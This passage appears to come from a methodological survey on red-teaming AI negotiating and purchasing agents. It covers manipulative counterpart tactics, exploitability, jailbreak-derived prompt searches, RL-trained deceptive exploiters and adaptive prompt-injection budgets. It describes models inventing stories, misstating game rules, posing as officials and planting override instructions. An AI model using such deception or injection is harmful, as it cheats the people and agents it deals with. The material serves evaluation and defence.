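Across eight models, the ratings for persuading and resisting had a correlation of 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Sakhawat and Sadab conclude that the two are distinct capabilities, but eight models are too few to show that. A correlation of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.42), yet the data are also compatible with a strong link. A second standard measure of correlation gives 0.63 for the same ratings.

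DeepSeek V3.2 was the best persuader and took more from each of the seven other models than any other opponent did, but it came fifth at resisting persuasion. GPT-5.2 was the best defender, keeping all its money in 65.7 per cent of games and losing about $4 on average. The choice of opponent mattered far more for Qwen3 Next 80B, which lost an average of $41 more to its strongest opponent than to its weakest. A tester who paired it with a weak persuader would have missed most of its vulnerability. It is safer to try several models as the counterpart and keep the one that extracts the most money.

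Defenders that asked for proof or credentials tended to keep more of their money (a correlation of 0.38 with success), while those that flatly refused tended to keep slightly less (−0.14). This is weak evidence that asking for proof *causes* better resistance, because better defenders may ask for proof more often, and defenders under heavy pressure have more occasions to refuse. An experiment could test this by instructing the same model to ask for proof in half of its games and to refuse in the other half.

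Persuaders that obtained money in three or more steps got 61.4 per cent of the endowment on average, compared with 22.2 per cent for those that made a single request. This comparison would exaggerate the advantage of gradual persuasion if the first group contains only persuaders whose targets paid at least three times, because it would leave out those that tried small steps and failed.

The persuader's prompt described a friendly salesperson or fundraiser, because models tend to refuse instructions to act as a scammer. The persuaders still invented people, organisations and stories of hardship. A mild role can therefore produce a deceptive counterpart, but the model improvises the lies, so a tester has to read the transcripts to find out which ones the defender faced.

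### Thirty thousand tactics for buying coffee beans

In *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* (May 2026), Huang, Payne and colleagues at Microsoft instead prescribed the tactics. They wanted ones that a human red team would be unlikely to think of. When they asked language models for manipulative tactics, they got standard ones, such as extreme opening offers and appeals to authority. They suspected that safety training already covers these, because its designers concentrate on tricks that work on humans.

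They therefore gave the model unrelated material to start from. A program combined each of 2,500 Wikipedia articles with a description of the market and asked the model for about a dozen tactics per article, roughly 30,000 in total. The article on negotiation led to a buyer who treats the beans as hostages and asks the seller to name a ransom. The article on activation functions, a component of neural networks, led to a buyer who claims that a mathematical fault in its wallet stops it from paying more than $3 a bean. Other buyers cited an invented "Geneva Coffee Convention" that capped the price at $2.

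The market has one buyer and one seller, and is a simplified version of Magentic Marketplace, a larger Microsoft simulation. The seller has ten beans and values each at $4. The buyer has $30 and values each bean at $8. They have five turns, in which they can make an offer, counter it, accept or walk away. Any price between $4 and $8 a bean benefits both. At $5, for example, the buyer can afford six beans. The seller ends with $30 in cash and four beans worth $16, a total of $46, up from $40. At $3, the buyer can buy all ten beans for $30, and the seller is $10 worse off than if it had refused. The researchers counted a seller as vulnerable whenever it accepted less than $4 a bean.

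GPT-5 first played both sides in 1,000 games with no prescribed tactics, and neither side made a loss. GPT-5 buyers then used the generated tactics against three sellers over thousands of games. Gemini 2.5 Flash sold at a loss in 0.2 per cent of them, GPT-5 in 0.5 per cent and the small model Qwen3-4B in 17.1 per cent.

The figure for GPT-5 is the easiest to interpret because it has a baseline of no losses in 1,000 games. That baseline is compatible with a true loss rate of up to about 0.3 per cent, so the tactics probably caused some losses, though the margin is small. Huang and colleagues give no baseline for Qwen3-4B, so some of its 17.1 per cent may come from ordinary bad bargaining.

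It is also unclear whether the strange stories caused the losses. Many of the tactics include a price below the seller's $4, but the baseline buyer was not told to bid that low. Testing a buyer told to insist on $3 without any story would show how much the story adds. The researchers report that sellers held firm against familiar pressure tactics, which supports their explanation, but they give no loss rates for those tactics.

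The seller had made no commitment to the buyer, so none of these losses came from a broken commitment. A tester could use the same pool to test commitments by giving the seller a rule to keep, such as never misstating its stock, and checking both its prices and whether its messages contain false claims.

### Strengths and limits of written instructions

Instructions for a counterpart take little effort to write, and the tester can read them. If the purchasing agent gives in to a counterpart that claims its wallet is broken, the tester can remove that claim from the instructions, run the encounter again and see whether the agent still gives in. Another developer can reuse the same instructions to test a different agent.

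*Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) builds the comparison into the test. Its benchmark contains 252 situations, such as disputing a refund or selling a bicycle, and the agent under test faces seven versions of the counterpart in each. One version is cooperative. Four others follow the same rules for conceding as the cooperative version and differ only in what they say, for example by adding a false deadline or an invented legal cap. Any difference in results between one of these four and the cooperative version therefore comes from the words, a control that the coffee-bean experiment lacks.

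Counterparts instructed to manipulate can still be weaker than they look, partly because models play manipulators badly. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had models portray 800 fictional characters and found that average fidelity fell from 3.21 for the most virtuous to 2.62 for villains. The models had particular trouble with deceit and manipulation, and often replaced them with plain aggression. This evidence is indirect, because other models judged the portrayals against the characters' traits, and a model that portrays villains poorly might still be a persuasive seller. Still, it suggests that an agent that withstands an insulting seller may not have faced a competent manipulator.

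Another reason is that a counterpart may fail to use an advantage. Liu notes that language-model counterparts often do not exploit a buyer's limit even when they know it. The benchmark therefore sets the counterpart's prices with a fixed program that always exploits a known limit. When a scripted agent added one sentence revealing its principal's limit, its average share of the available surplus fell from 0.70 to zero. A language-model counterpart might not have exploited the disclosure, and the tester would then have recorded it as harmless.

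Poor bargaining can also hide manipulation. Microsoft Research's *SocialReasoning-Bench* tested GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash against adversarial counterparts, some of which used whimsical tactics. When buying a product, the agents did about as badly with adversarial sellers as with benign ones. But they were already giving up nearly all the surplus to benign sellers, so the similar results don't show that they resisted manipulation. In meeting scheduling, where the agents had more to lose, adversarial counterparts pushed GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash into substantially worse outcomes.

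The most serious limit of Microsoft's pool of attacks, as of any fixed list, is that it does not adapt during play. Using Wikipedia made the pool far more varied, but the researchers generated it beforehand and did not use the sellers' responses to improve it. A supplier that keeps revising its prompt according to profit, as in the search by Wang and colleagues, may find an attack outside the pool.

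The average over a pool of tactics also understates the danger from the best one. If buyers used all 30,000 tactics equally often, a loss rate of 0.5 per cent could mean that every tactic works once in 200 attempts, or that 150 tactics always work and the other 29,850 never do. In the second case, a supplier that finds one of the 150 can win every negotiation. The best tactic can also differ from one agent to another. Among the 17 open-weight models that Liu tested, instructions hidden in the counterpart's message were the most effective pressure on average, but not the most effective for nine of the models.

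A tester can find out which case applies by running each successful tactic many more times against the same agent. These runs have to be new games, because in a pool this large some tactics will succeed once by luck. The tester should then report the best tactic's success rate in the new games, alongside the average for the pool.

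## Counterparts optimised against the agent under test

A supplier can keep revising its messages according to the prices it gets, instead of guessing which of 30,000 tactics works on the purchasing agent. A tester can automate this process to produce an *optimised counterpart*, which a search selects because it earns the most against a particular agent.

### Exploitability

*Exploitability* is the most that any counterpart could gain on average against a fixed agent, compared with a reference value. "Fixed" means that the agent's model, prompt and settings stay the same while the counterpart looks for weaknesses. Game theorists call the counterpart that achieves the maximum the *best response*, so:

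exploitability = average payoff of the best response − reference value

For the purchasing agent, a natural reference is an even split of the $40 surplus, which gives the supplier $20. If no supplier could get the agent to pay more than $79, the best supplier would gain $79 − $40 = $39, and the agent's exploitability would be $39 − $20 = $19. If some message gets the agent to pay $95 every time, the supplier gains $55 and the exploitability is at least $35.

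The right reference value depends on the game. For two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) uses what each player gets when both play perfectly. Trade is different because both sides lose if a good deal falls through. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, from a workshop at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, uses a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. The researchers chose auctions, markets and public goods games simple enough to calculate the equilibria, and compared language-model negotiators with those predictions. The negotiators conceded too much and gave way to pressure and to *anchoring*, in which an extreme opening figure pulls the other side towards it. Because an equilibrium follows from the rules of the game, this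 reference value does not depend on which opponents the tester picks.

However, an equilibrium is a poor reference for testing cooperation. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs given earlier, the equilibrium is for both players to defect and get 1 point each. Against an agent that always cooperates, the best response is to defect and get 5, so the agent's exploitability is 4 points a round. An agent that plays *tit-for-tat* cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Over ten rounds, the best response to it is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, for an average of (9 × 3 + 5) / 10 = 3.2 points. Measured from the equilibrium, tit-for-tat has an exploitability of 2.2 points a round, but most of that is the reward for mutual cooperation.

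If the reference is instead the 3 points each player gets from mutual cooperation, exploitability is 2 for the unconditional cooperator and 0.2 for tit-for-tat, which describes both more fairly. An agent that always defects has an exploitability of 1 − 3 = −2, the lowest of all. Low exploitability is therefore not evidence that an agent keeps cooperative commitments, because an agent can achieve it by never cooperating.

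### Why a failed search does not prove robustness

Exploitability is defined by the best of all possible counterparts, but a tester can try only some of them. No counterpart can earn more on average than the best response, so a search gives a *lower bound* on exploitability. If a supplier reliably gets $85, the purchasing agent's exploitability is at least (85 − 40) − 20 = $25. If no supplier in the search gets more than $60, the tester knows only that exploitability is at least zero, and a supplier might still get $95 with a message that nobody tried.

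Evaluators have to measure the winning counterpart again in new games, as they would the best tactic from a written pool, because its result in the games used to select it is partly luck.

Best responses can be calculated exactly in small games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) does this by linear programming, and warns that tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that have only learned those opponents' flaws. An agent that reads free text can receive far too many messages for such a calculation. Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, in *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, make the problem manageable by treating each language model as a single strategy and estimating a game between the models. A best response in this game is only the best among the models included, so it too gives a lower bound.

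Timbers and colleagues measured how much a search for exploits can miss. In a simplified two-player poker game, they tested two search methods against deliberately bad players whose exploitability they could calculate exactly. One method learned to exploit its opponent through play, and the other used a hand-written rule for valuing poker positions. Against a player that always calls, the learned search found 69 per cent of the possible winnings and the hand-written one found 99 per cent. Against a player that moves at random, the learned search found 99 per cent and the hand-written one found 65 per cent. A tester using only one method would have underestimated how exploitable one of these players was by about a third, and could not have detected the error from the results.

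Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess program with one obscure losing line is exactly as exploitable as a program that always resigns. They suggest also looking at how much training a counterpart needs before it starts to win.

The best-known optimised counterparts come from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human. The attacker loses to human amateurs, but it won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo by luring the program into serious blunders. KataGo's developer then added positions from the attack to the program's training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) found in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that the original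 attacker never beat the retrained program, but that further training raised the attacker's win rate to 92 per cent. They also trained attackers and defenders in turn for nine rounds. Three of the defenders seemed unusually robust until the final attacker beat them too, and the researchers concluded that the earlier attackers had got stuck during training.

Some researchers who test language-model agents acknowledge the same limit in their own results. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trains agents to protect their principal's private information. Its test opponents probe once and never rephrase a question that the agent has refused, so the researchers call their leakage figures a lower bound. In *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026), an automated attacker failed against agents that operate a web browser, with at most five queries for each starting attack. The researchers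 decline to infer that a stronger search would also fail.

### A search guided only by profit

In *Profit is the Red Team*, Wang and colleagues ran such a search on bargaining agents. They used four games of up to ten turns, and in each turn a player can send a message, make a formal move such as an offer, or do both:

- *Ultimatum bargaining* is the game described earlier, in which two players with costs of 30 each divide 100 points.
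- In a *first-price auction*, two bidders who each value an item at 30 submit one sealed bid. The higher bidder wins and pays their own bid.
- In *bilateral trade*, a buyer and a seller agree a price, with the same values of 80 and 40 as in the purchasing agent's case.
- In a *provision-point game*, two players contribute to a project that goes ahead only if their contributions reach a threshold.

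The search for a more profitable counterpart prompt adapts Tree of Attacks with Pruning, a method for finding prompts that get round a model's safety training. It works as follows:

1. Start with a pool of prompts for the counterpart.
2. Write three variants of each prompt in the pool.
3. Play each variant against the agent under test for several games and average the counterpart's profit.
4. Keep the four most profitable variants as the new pool.
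5. Repeat from step 2 until there have been five rounds, then return the most profitable prompt.

The search has a *branching factor* of three (the variants of each prompt), a *width* of four (the surviving prompts) and a *depth* of five (the rounds). A full pool produces 4 × 3 = 12 variants a round, or 60 in five rounds, which is a small search. In the published pseudocode, only the new variants compete for a place in the next pool, so the search can lose a good prompt if its variants do worse. For both reasons, the profits it found may be well below the maximum.

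Many automated attack searches use another model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Here the only signal is the counterpart's profit, which the rules of the game determine exactly. The tester doesn't need to define manipulation in advance, and there is no judge model that could misread a transcript.

Profit is the wrong signal for testing commitments, because a search for profitable messages can move away from the ones that make an agent lie. Suppose a supplier's message pressures the purchasing agent into inventing a rival quote of $50, and the supplier lowers its price in response. The message made the agent break a commitment, but it also cost the supplier money, so the search would discard it. To look for broken commitments, the tester would have to reward the counterpart for causing them.

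### What the search took from six models

Wang and colleagues ran the search against six models, with GPT-5.2 always playing the counterpart. They then played 20 new games with the starting prompt and 20 with the optimised one. These are the average points in ultimatum bargaining:

| Agent under test | Counterpart, starting prompt | Counterpart, optimised prompt | Agent under test, facing the optimised prompt |
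|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.45 | −24.45 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.85 | −17.85 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.25 | −15.25 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.25 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.25 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

The first five models all lost points on average. For each model, its average and the counterpart's add up to exactly 40, the surplus from one deal, so every game ended in a deal.

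GPT-5.2 also lost heavily, although the counterpart's average of 39.1 could suggest that it kept a tiny profit. GPT-5.2's own average was −13.1, so the two add up to 39.1 − 13.1 = 26. A deal adds 40 points to that total and a failed negotiation adds nothing, so 26 / 40 = 65 per cent of the games, or 13 out of 20, ended in a deal. In those games the counterpart gained about 39.1 / 0.65 = 60 points and GPT-5.2 lost about 13.1 / 0.65 = 20, which is the result of accepting 10 points out of 100 with a cost of 30.

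So GPT-5.2 walked away from about a third of the games and accepted very bad terms in the rest. It is the most robust of the six models when measured by the counterpart's profit, but it lost much more than Kimi-K2, which accepted a slightly bad deal every time. A tester who published only the counterpart's average profit would have missed GPT-5.2's losses.

Wang and colleagues give the two averages in separate tables, so the calculation assumes that both describe the same 20 games. Their uncertainty figures support this assumption. The 95 per cent interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 25.28 to 52.92, about 13.8 points either side of 39.1, and 13 deals worth 60 points each plus seven failures would give an interval of almost exactly that width.

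The paper labels these as intervals for the increase in the counterpart's profit, but they are centred on the profit after optimisation. The increase against GPT-5.2 was 18.85 points, which lies outside the interval given for it. Subtracting the starting average of 20.25 from that interval gives a range of roughly 5 to 33 points for the increase, or somewhat wider once the uncertainty in the starting average is included. The direction of the effect is clear for all six models, but 20 games are too few to estimate its size precisely for GPT-5.2. Those games also used a single optimised prompt, so they don't show how much the result would vary if the search were run again.

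The other games gave similar results. In bilateral trade, the counterpart was the buyer, and its average profit against GPT-OSS-120B rose from 29.1 to 60.26. If every game ended in a deal, the seller accepted about $20 on average for something that cost it $40. The buyer averaged more than 40 against every model except GPT-5.2, against which it averaged 36.75. In the auction, the optimised bidder averaged 29.15 points out of a possible 30 against GPT-OSS-120B, so it was winning with bids close to zero.

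These losses are far more frequent than the 0.5 per cent that Huang and colleagues found for GPT-5 with tactics not optimised against it. The games and models also differ, so the search may not explain the whole gap.

### Persuasion and hijacking

The optimised counterparts often posed as platform officials or as evaluators running a test. Some invented technical faults that supposedly reversed the scoring. Others claimed that time was short, offered a narrow choice of bad options or asked for the lowest price the other side would take. In the auction, some proposed that both sides bid low, then broke their own promise by bidding higher. A few recurring tactics were ordinary bargaining, such as offering an even split.

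Wang and colleagues conclude that the counterparts relied mainly on negotiation tactics rather than prompt injection, but their examples make this less certain. For each of the four games, the categories they found include messages that plant instructions for the other agent, some telling it to disregard its earlier ones. They do not break down the profit by category, so an unknown part of the losses may come from prompt injection. A tester who wants to know whether a supplier can get the purchasing agent to abandon a commitment through negotiation alone could run the search twice, once with planted instructions allowed and once with a filter that removes them.

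### Repairing the agent with rules

The same games can also help build a defence. Wang and colleagues took the games in which the agent under test did worst and had the agent's own model summarise the recurring mistakes as a short list of rules. They put the rules at the start of the agent's prompt and changed nothing else. In ultimatum bargaining, all six models went from a loss to a profit against the same counterpart, with averages ranging from 1.55 points for MiniMax-M2.5 to 9.3 for GPT-5.2.

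This is good evidence that the rules stop the attacks they came from, but weaker evidence that they stop new ones, because the counterpart kept the prompt it had before the repair. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds this weakness in most evaluations of agent security. Wang and colleagues mention preliminary tests, without giving figures, in which they optimised the counterpart again after the repair. The agents still did well in most settings, but a minority of cases needed further rounds of attack and repair. The Go program that Tseng and colleagues studied also looked safe until its attacker resumed training.

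The repaired agents still earned far less than the roughly 20 points an even split would give them. An average of 5 points could mean an agent accepts a poor deal every time, or that it gets a fair deal in a quarter of the games and refuses the rest. The published tests pair the repaired agents only with attackers, so they don't show whether the rules also make an agent refuse honest offers. *A Systematic Survey* points to the same gap across the field, where evaluations report how many attacks a defence stops but not how much legitimate behaviour it blocks. A company that adds such rules to its purchasing agent should also test it with ordinary suppliers.

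The intervals for the improvement are also too narrow. The interval for Qwen3-32B has zero width, although the model's scores before the repair varied from game to game. The improvements are large enough that this hardly affects the conclusion.

### Exploiters trained by reinforcement learning

Unlike rewriting a prompt, *reinforcement learning* changes the counterpart's model, adjusting its weights so that behaviour that earned a higher reward becomes more likely. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) used it in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* to train exploiters for a game they call Trust-and-Split.

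Two players divide ten coins in each of ten rounds. Each player has a private rock-paper-scissors hand, and the player with the winning hand values a coin at 10 points while the other values it at 1. Each sends one message, then both state at the same time how many coins they want. If they ask for more than ten in total, they get coins in proportion to their claims. Players who honestly give every coin to whoever values it more earn 100 points in half the rounds and nothing in the others, an average of 50 per round. Players who always claim everything get five coins each, an average of (50 + 5) / 2 = 27.5 points per round.

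The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B to maximise its own points against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, Qwen began to outscore its opponent. One tactic was to misstate the rules, for example by telling an opponent holding rock that scissors beats rock, and then claim the coins. GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. It reasoned about the arithmetic but did not consider whether the other player was lying. A similar exploiter succeeded against GPT-5 nano after about 150 steps, though this result comes from a single training run.

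A counterpart can thus exploit a model many times its size if it trains against that model directly. However, both victims ran at low reasoning effort, and with more reasoning they might well have noticed that scissors does not beat rock. The victims had also made no commitments, so these results again concern exploitation rather than broken commitments.

Both victims stayed fixed during training. If an agent keeps learning from its interactions, a counterpart can also influence what it learns, which the definition of exploitability leaves out. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), language-model agents influenced how their opponents learned in repeated games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and used this influence to reach outcomes that favoured themselves.

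### Agents trained to reciprocate

When Piche and colleagues trained two agents together, each on its own reward, every model family they tried became greedy in all the games. They then tried *Advantage Alignment*, which changes how training assigns credit to an action. An action's *advantage* is how much better a player did after taking it than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to the player's own advantage. Leaving out the discounts for time, Advantage Alignment uses:

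credit = own advantage now + β × other player's advantage now × sum of own past advantages

The added term, weighted by β, rewards actions that help the other player when the agent has been doing well, meaning the sum of its past advantages is positive, and actions that hurt the other player when the sum is negative. Training on this formula produced behaviour much like tit-for-tat. Telling an untrained model to play tit-for-tat worked in the prisoner's dilemma but did not produce robust cooperation in Trust-and-Split.

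The table gives average points per round in Trust-and-Split for three kinds of agent, all based on Qwen-2.5-7B:

| Training | With another agent of the same kind | Against a greedy agent | Greedy agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On both players' total reward | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| On own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |

A greedy agent scores 27.5 points against another greedy agent, 30.0 against an Advantage Alignment agent, and 50.6 against an unconditional cooperator. Relative to playing another greedy agent, it gains 23.1 points from the unconditional cooperator but only 2.5 from the Advantage Alignment agent.

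Those greedy agents had not trained against the agents they were exploiting. For a more demanding test, the researchers trained new exploiters directly against fixed Advantage Alignment agents, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. Over eight runs, the exploiters learned to cooperate because they earned more that way than by cheating a partner that retaliates.

This is better evidence than a test with fixed opponents, but it still shows only that a search for weaknesses failed, and Piche and colleagues say they cannot offer a worst-case guarantee. They searched with one small model and one training method. Advantage Alignment was also unreliable. Two of its eight training runs produced greedy agents, and all three attempts with another model, Olmo 3 7B, broke down. If the fixed agents in the demanding test included the two greedy ones, part of the apparent robustness came from agents that never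 cooperated.

The agents that did learn to reciprocate were not always fair. When paired with unconditional cooperators, Advantage Alignment agents averaged 44.9 points and their partners averaged 37.1, although two unconditional cooperators would have earned almost 50 each. The agents had not promised to share fairly, so they broke no commitment. A purchasing agent with the same tendency would be hard for a hostile supplier to exploit, but it might still break a promise of fair dealing to a supplier that trusted it. To check for this, a tester would need to pair it with a trusting counterpart as well as a hostile one.

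## Attack budgets

Two testers can run the same supplier against the same purchasing agent and reach opposite verdicts, if one allows a single negotiation and the other allows 200 and lets the supplier keep notes. No single number can stand for the attack budget, because its parts change the result in different ways:

| Part of the budget | Question about the supplier | Usual effect of allowing more |
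|---|---|---|
| Attempts | How many separate negotiations may it start? | A rare failure has more chances to occur |
| Turns per attempt | How many messages may it send in each one? | It can build up pressure, but the purchasing agent sees its earlier tricks |
| Search before the test | How many prompts may its owner try out first? | Its first real attempt is stronger |
| Model strength | Which model runs it? | It usually finds better arguments |
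| Knowledge | Can it see the purchasing agent's instructions or price limit? | It can aim at a known rule or price |
| Memory | What does each side carry over between negotiations? | The supplier's memory helps the supplier, and the purchasing agent's memory often helps the purchasing agent |
| Power to impose costs | Can it stall, walk away or lodge a complaint? | Keeping the commitment becomes more expensive |

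### Knowledge, pressure and model strength

Information helps a counterpart only if the counterpart acts on it. To measure what knowing a price limit is worth, Liu had two small models, Gemma-4-E4B and Qwen3.5-4B, negotiate with a programmed counterpart that always exploits a known limit, and added a sentence revealing the model's limit to its first message. When the model reached a deal both with and without the added sentence, and had not revealed the limit on its own, its share of the available surplus fell by about 0.3. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) instead told language-model negotiators what the other side wanted. The models described those preferences accurately and early in their reasoning, but did not reliably get better deals.

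Pressure that leaves the agent worse off works better than purely verbal pressure. Liu counted how often 17 open-weight models reached the right outcome without exceeding their principal's limit or authority or leaking its secrets. They did so in 38 per cent of negotiations with a cooperative counterpart, and a false deadline made no measurable difference. A counterpart that opened with a very low offer and conceded slowly reduced the rate by 7 percentage points, and one that stonewalled reduced it by 9. The low opening also raised the share of negotiations with a breach by 6 points. These breaches were of duties to the principal, so the experiment doesn't show whether stalling would also make an agent break a promise to the counterpart.

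The evidence on model strength comes mostly from jailbreaks, attacks that get a model to produce what its safety training should make it refuse. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) finds that the gap between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general test of knowledge and reasoning predicts how often jailbreaks succeed. If bargaining follows the same pattern, a good test result loses value as suppliers gain access to stronger models.

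### At least one success in many attempts

The effect of extra attempts is easy to calculate if they are *independent*, meaning that the result of one does not change the chances of another. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p, and all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a purchasing agent has GPT-5's 0.5 per cent loss rate in the coffee-bean market and takes part in 200 negotiations. It avoids a loss in all of them with probability 0.995^200 = 0.367, so the chance of at least one loss is about 63 per cent. The company should expect one loss on average, but it might expect none if it read only the 0.5 per cent figure.

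Repetition alone can uncover failures that a single test misses. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small and old model. It refused all 50 when they sent each request once. When they sent each one 100 times, a check that looked only for the usual refusal phrases counted at least one successful attack for every request, while a language model acting as judge counted at least one for half of them.

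A scorer's mistakes accumulate as the number of attempts grows. If a scorer wrongly flags 1 per cent of an honest agent's replies, it will report at least one failure in about 60 per cent of runs with 90 attempts. A tester who allows many attempts should therefore check the flagged failures by hand.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula also needs p to stay the same from one attempt to the next. In the earlier case where 150 of the 30,000 tactics always work and the rest never do, the same 0.5 per cent average has very different consequences depending on how the supplier chooses its tactics over 200 negotiations:

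| How the supplier chooses | Chance of at least one win | Average number of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Draws a new tactic at random each time | 63% | 1 |
| Draws one tactic and uses it every time | 0.5% | 1 |
| Draws at random until a tactic works, then repeats it | 63% | 74 |

The figure of 74 is the sum of the supplier's chances of winning each negotiation. The probability that it has found a working tactic by negotiation t is 1 − 0.995^t, and once it has found one, it always wins. A tester who stopped every run at the first success would miss this damage, because a supplier that remembers what worked has the same 63 per cent chance of winning at least once as one that remembers nothing.

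*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) deals with part of the problem by letting the success probability p vary between cases and separating repeated attempts on one case from attempts that each use a new case. Repeated attempts on one case succeed less often than the simple formula predicts, because a hard case is hard on every attempt. This approach still assumes that the attacker learns nothing from its failures.

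A supplier that does learn can raise its chance of a first win too. If the purchasing agent rejects a false deadline but asks for details about a supposed marketplace rule, the supplier can build its next attempt around the rule. The calculation then needs a separate probability for each attempt:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

Here p₂ is the chance that the second attempt succeeds after the first has failed, and so on. *Time-To-Inconsistency* (2025) uses this approach for conversations in which a user keeps challenging a model's correct answer. It estimates the *hazard* of the first wrong answer, which is the risk in each round that the model gives a wrong answer if it has not done so yet.

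Learning also changes what counts as one trial. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, treats an adaptive attack with several passes as a single trial with its own budget. By the same rule, 200 negotiations with one supplier that learns count as one trial. To estimate how often such a supplier succeeds, a tester has to repeat the whole series many times, each time starting with a supplier that has no history.

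### Fifteen rounds of adaptive attack

The most detailed measurements of these effects come from security. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) gave agents 21 tasks, such as drafting replies to support tickets or summarising the reviews of a scientific paper. The attacker controls some of the text that the agent reads and tries to make the agent reveal protected information or take a forbidden decision. The experiments are useful here for what they show about budgets, but the success rates do not carry over to cooperative commitments, because these injection and disclosure tasks involve no bargaining and the agent has promised the attacker nothing.

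Each battle lasts up to 15 rounds and stops at the first success. The attacker sees its earlier attempts, the agent's replies and feedback from the scoring program, while the agent starts every round with no memory of the previous ones. In a market, each round would therefore be a new negotiation rather than another turn in the same one. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles in every combination, with five battles per task and pairing, for 945 battles in all. The attackers had succeeded in these shares of battles by the end of each round:

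| Rounds allowed | Against Opus 4.6 | Against GPT-5.4 | Against Gemini 2.5 Pro | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% | 5.1% |
| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% | 9.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% | 11.4% |

A one-round test would have found almost nothing. The success rate was still rising when the battles ended after 15 rounds, a limit Jain and colleagues chose to save computation. The abstract on the ICML website gives slightly higher rates after 15 rounds, 8.3 to 19.0 per cent. Defining success by a broader check for protected text raises the total number of successes from 108 to 152.

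Assuming independent attempts at the first-round success rate of 3 in 945, the formula predicts success in 4.7 per cent of battles after 15 rounds, less than half the actual figure. Three successes are too few to rule out independence, but the later rounds also suggest that the attempts are not independent. The hazard rises from 0.3 per cent in round one to about 1.7 per cent per round in rounds two and three, then falls to between 0.5 and 0.8 per cent. It would be expected to rise if the attacker learns from the first replies, and to fall once the easiest battles are over.

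### What each side remembers

In a separate experiment on three of the tasks, Jain and colleagues gave attackers 15 attempts, either with or without access to their previous attempts, the agent's replies and the scoring feedback. Attackers succeeded in 13 of 36 battles with this history and in none of 36 without it, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

The attacker without history could not see what it had already tried, so it may have repeated itself. The experiment shows that the whole record matters, but it does not show how much of the benefit comes from studying the agent's replies and how much from avoiding repetition. A third group that saw only its own earlier attempts would separate these two effects. The benefit also depended on the attacker's model, since Opus 4.6 won 11 of the 13 battles and GPT-5.4 won two.

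The agent's memory matters as well. Here Opus 4.6 was always the attacker, and the researchers varied both whether the agent remembered earlier rounds and what they told the attacker about this:

| Attacker's instructions | Agent without memory | Agent with memory |
|---|---|---|
| Written for separate sessions | 31 of 54 | 17 of 54 |
| Written for one continuing conversation | 2 of 54 | 8 of 54 |

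With the instructions for separate sessions, memory reduced the attacker's success rate from 57 to 31 per cent. Almost all the reduction came from one task, extracting action items from a meeting, where successful attacks fell from 13 of 18 to 1 of 18. On the other two tasks combined, they fell only from 18 of 36 to 16 of 36. Memory probably helps an agent that can recognise a repeated trick, but this experiment does not show that it helps in general.

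The bottom row is harder to interpret. Instructions that correctly described an agent with memory should have helped the attacker, but it won 8 battles with them and 17 with the incorrect ones. The lower figure may therefore reflect worse instructions rather than a safer agent. A tester who changes what the agent remembers should try several sets of instructions for the attacker and keep the most successful one.

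### Choosing and combining attackers

Across all 945 battles, the success rate as the attacker was 16.8 per cent for Opus 4.6, 12.1 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 per cent for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 is newer than Gemini 2.5 Pro, so general capability was a poor guide to attack success in this case. One possible reason is that some attackers refuse to write attacks, which Jain and colleagues list as a limit of their method. They also held a competition in which participants wrote their own attacking and defending programs, all using gpt-oss-20b. Average success rates differed by 23.3 percentage points between attacking programs and by 26.5 points between defending ones. A counterpart's strength therefore depends heavily on the software around its model, so reporting only the model's name leaves out important information.

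Using several attackers also increases the number of attacks found. Against each agent, the three attackers together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone:

| Agent under test | Best single attacker | All three attackers | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 15 | 25 | 1.7 |
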